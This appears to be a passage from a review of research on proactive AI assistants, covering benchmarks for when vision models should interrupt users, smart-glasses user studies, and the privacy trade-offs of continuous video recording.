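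Fine-tuning stopped most of Qwen3-VL-8B's unnecessary interruptions, but the model also missed more chances to help. The share of its remarks that were well timed rose from 15% to 72%, while it helped in only 50% of the periods when help was needed, down from 77%. The training and test data came from the same process, in which AI models invented the users and chose when they needed help, so real users may not benefit as much.

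Cui, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention*, found both too much speech and too much silence. Their test, P³IBench, has 533 tasks in which a model receives an instruction and then watches a video. The tasks include reporting events, warning of accidents or crimes, and correcting mistakes in jobs such as packing. The score for each response falls with its distance in time from the right moment and with repetition:

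$$\text{score} = \frac{c \, e^{-0.05\,|t - \tau|}}{n}$$

Here $c$ is the correctness of the best-matched response, $t$ is the time the model gave it, $\tau$ is the right time and $n$ is the number of responses the model gave for that event. A correct warning that comes 10 seconds late scores 0.61, and giving it three times lowers the score to 0.20.

The best of the 12 models, GPT-5.6 Luna, averaged 46.6 out of 100 overall and 29.9 on correcting mistakes. Its overall average fell to 38.8 under a stricter version that gave less credit for speaking early. General-purpose models tended to repeat themselves. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave three or more responses in 53 of 100 accident periods and scored 21.3 on that task, but would have scored 71.4 without the penalty for repetition. Models built to speak unprompted could be too quiet instead. JoyVL stayed silent in 79% of the accident periods and MMDuet2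 in all of them.

An assistant may also need to remember what happened hours or days earlier. *Vinci2* (Gong, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces EgoServe, which contains over 3,000 opportunities to help in about 128 hours of first-person video. These opportunities range from warning someone who is scrubbing a knife with bare hands to suggesting a better routine after several days. A response counts only if it is the right kind of help and falls within a set time margin, which is between 10 and 60 seconds depending on the source of the video. Missed opportunities and false alarms both lower the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100.

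GPT-5-mini scored 4.7 and EgoMemo scored 8.0. EgoMemo is an agent that also uses GPT-5-mini for reasoning, but it keeps summaries, images and a network of facts from earlier video. Some of its clearest gains were on help that depended on previous days, where GPT-5-mini often scored zero. Both scores are very low, but they may understate how useful the responses would be. Gemini proposed the list of opportunities to help and people checked it, so a helpful remark that wasn't on the list would count as a false alarm.

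### What users accept

*Pro²Assist* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested unrequested help with people wearing smart glasses. The system follows tasks such as making tea or a sandwich and displays instructions for each step. Its timeliness score is 1 if it responds at the start of the period when help is useful, about 0.37 at the end, and 0 if it misses the period or identifies the wrong step. Its average score was up to 2.29 times that of the comparison systems. Participants did assigned tasks for which the system had expert instructions, so it mainly had to infer their progress rather than their goal.

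Of the 20 participants, 90% found the help useful and 95% found the timing excellent or acceptable. Only 55% called the help minimally intrusive, while 20% found it somewhat lengthy or excessive. Most of that 20% had done the task before and wanted shorter messages. One participant was still scooping peanut butter when the system announced that the step was over. A check that allowed a new message only when the person's progress changed cut perceived intrusiveness by more than half.

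These results are encouraging for short, unfamiliar tasks. But the participants were 27 years old on average and their recordings lasted about five and a half minutes each, so the study can't show whether people would tolerate such messages all day.

### Interruption and privacy

Asking a question interrupts the person, but the assistant records only what they choose to answer. With continuous video, the assistant can wait and watch without interrupting, but it also records private moments and anyone else in the room. Visitors may not know that they are being filmed, and the person wearing the camera can't consent for them. An always-on microphone raises similar problems when it records conversations.

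The study of Pro²Assist offers little evidence on whether people accept the camera. Its question about intrusiveness was about excessive messages, and its questions about preferences were about delay and the form of delivery, so someone who welcomed the instructions could still object to the camera.

One reply is that the device could process the video itself, so that the footage never leaves the home. Judging by Xu and colleagues' measurements, this is feasible but slow. Their system took 0.49 seconds to respond on a powerful graphics processor and 4.51 seconds on a small computer suited to local use. About a third of participants wanted help within one second. Larger models also performed better, so local processing may reduce accuracy too. Local processing also protects people from only some uses of the data. Some of EgoMemo's gains over GPT-5-mini depended on records of earlier days,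 which could expose a visitor or a family member even if the records never left the device.

Another option is to collect less data. Xu and colleagues describe earlier assistants that followed people's progress with a smartwatch's microphone and motion sensors, without a camera. A device could also turn on its camera only when the person asks for help, but it would then miss the earlier actions that inverse planning relies on.

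With less evidence, an assistant will have to ask more questions or make more mistakes. In the hot-water bottle example, the expected loss was 3.5 seconds from watching for the next action and 5 seconds from asking. The camera therefore saved 1.5 seconds, and many people might reasonably prefer answering a question to being filmed. A camera is easier to justify when a mistake is dangerous and the person wouldn't think to ask for help, such as when they leave the kitchen with a pan still on the heat.
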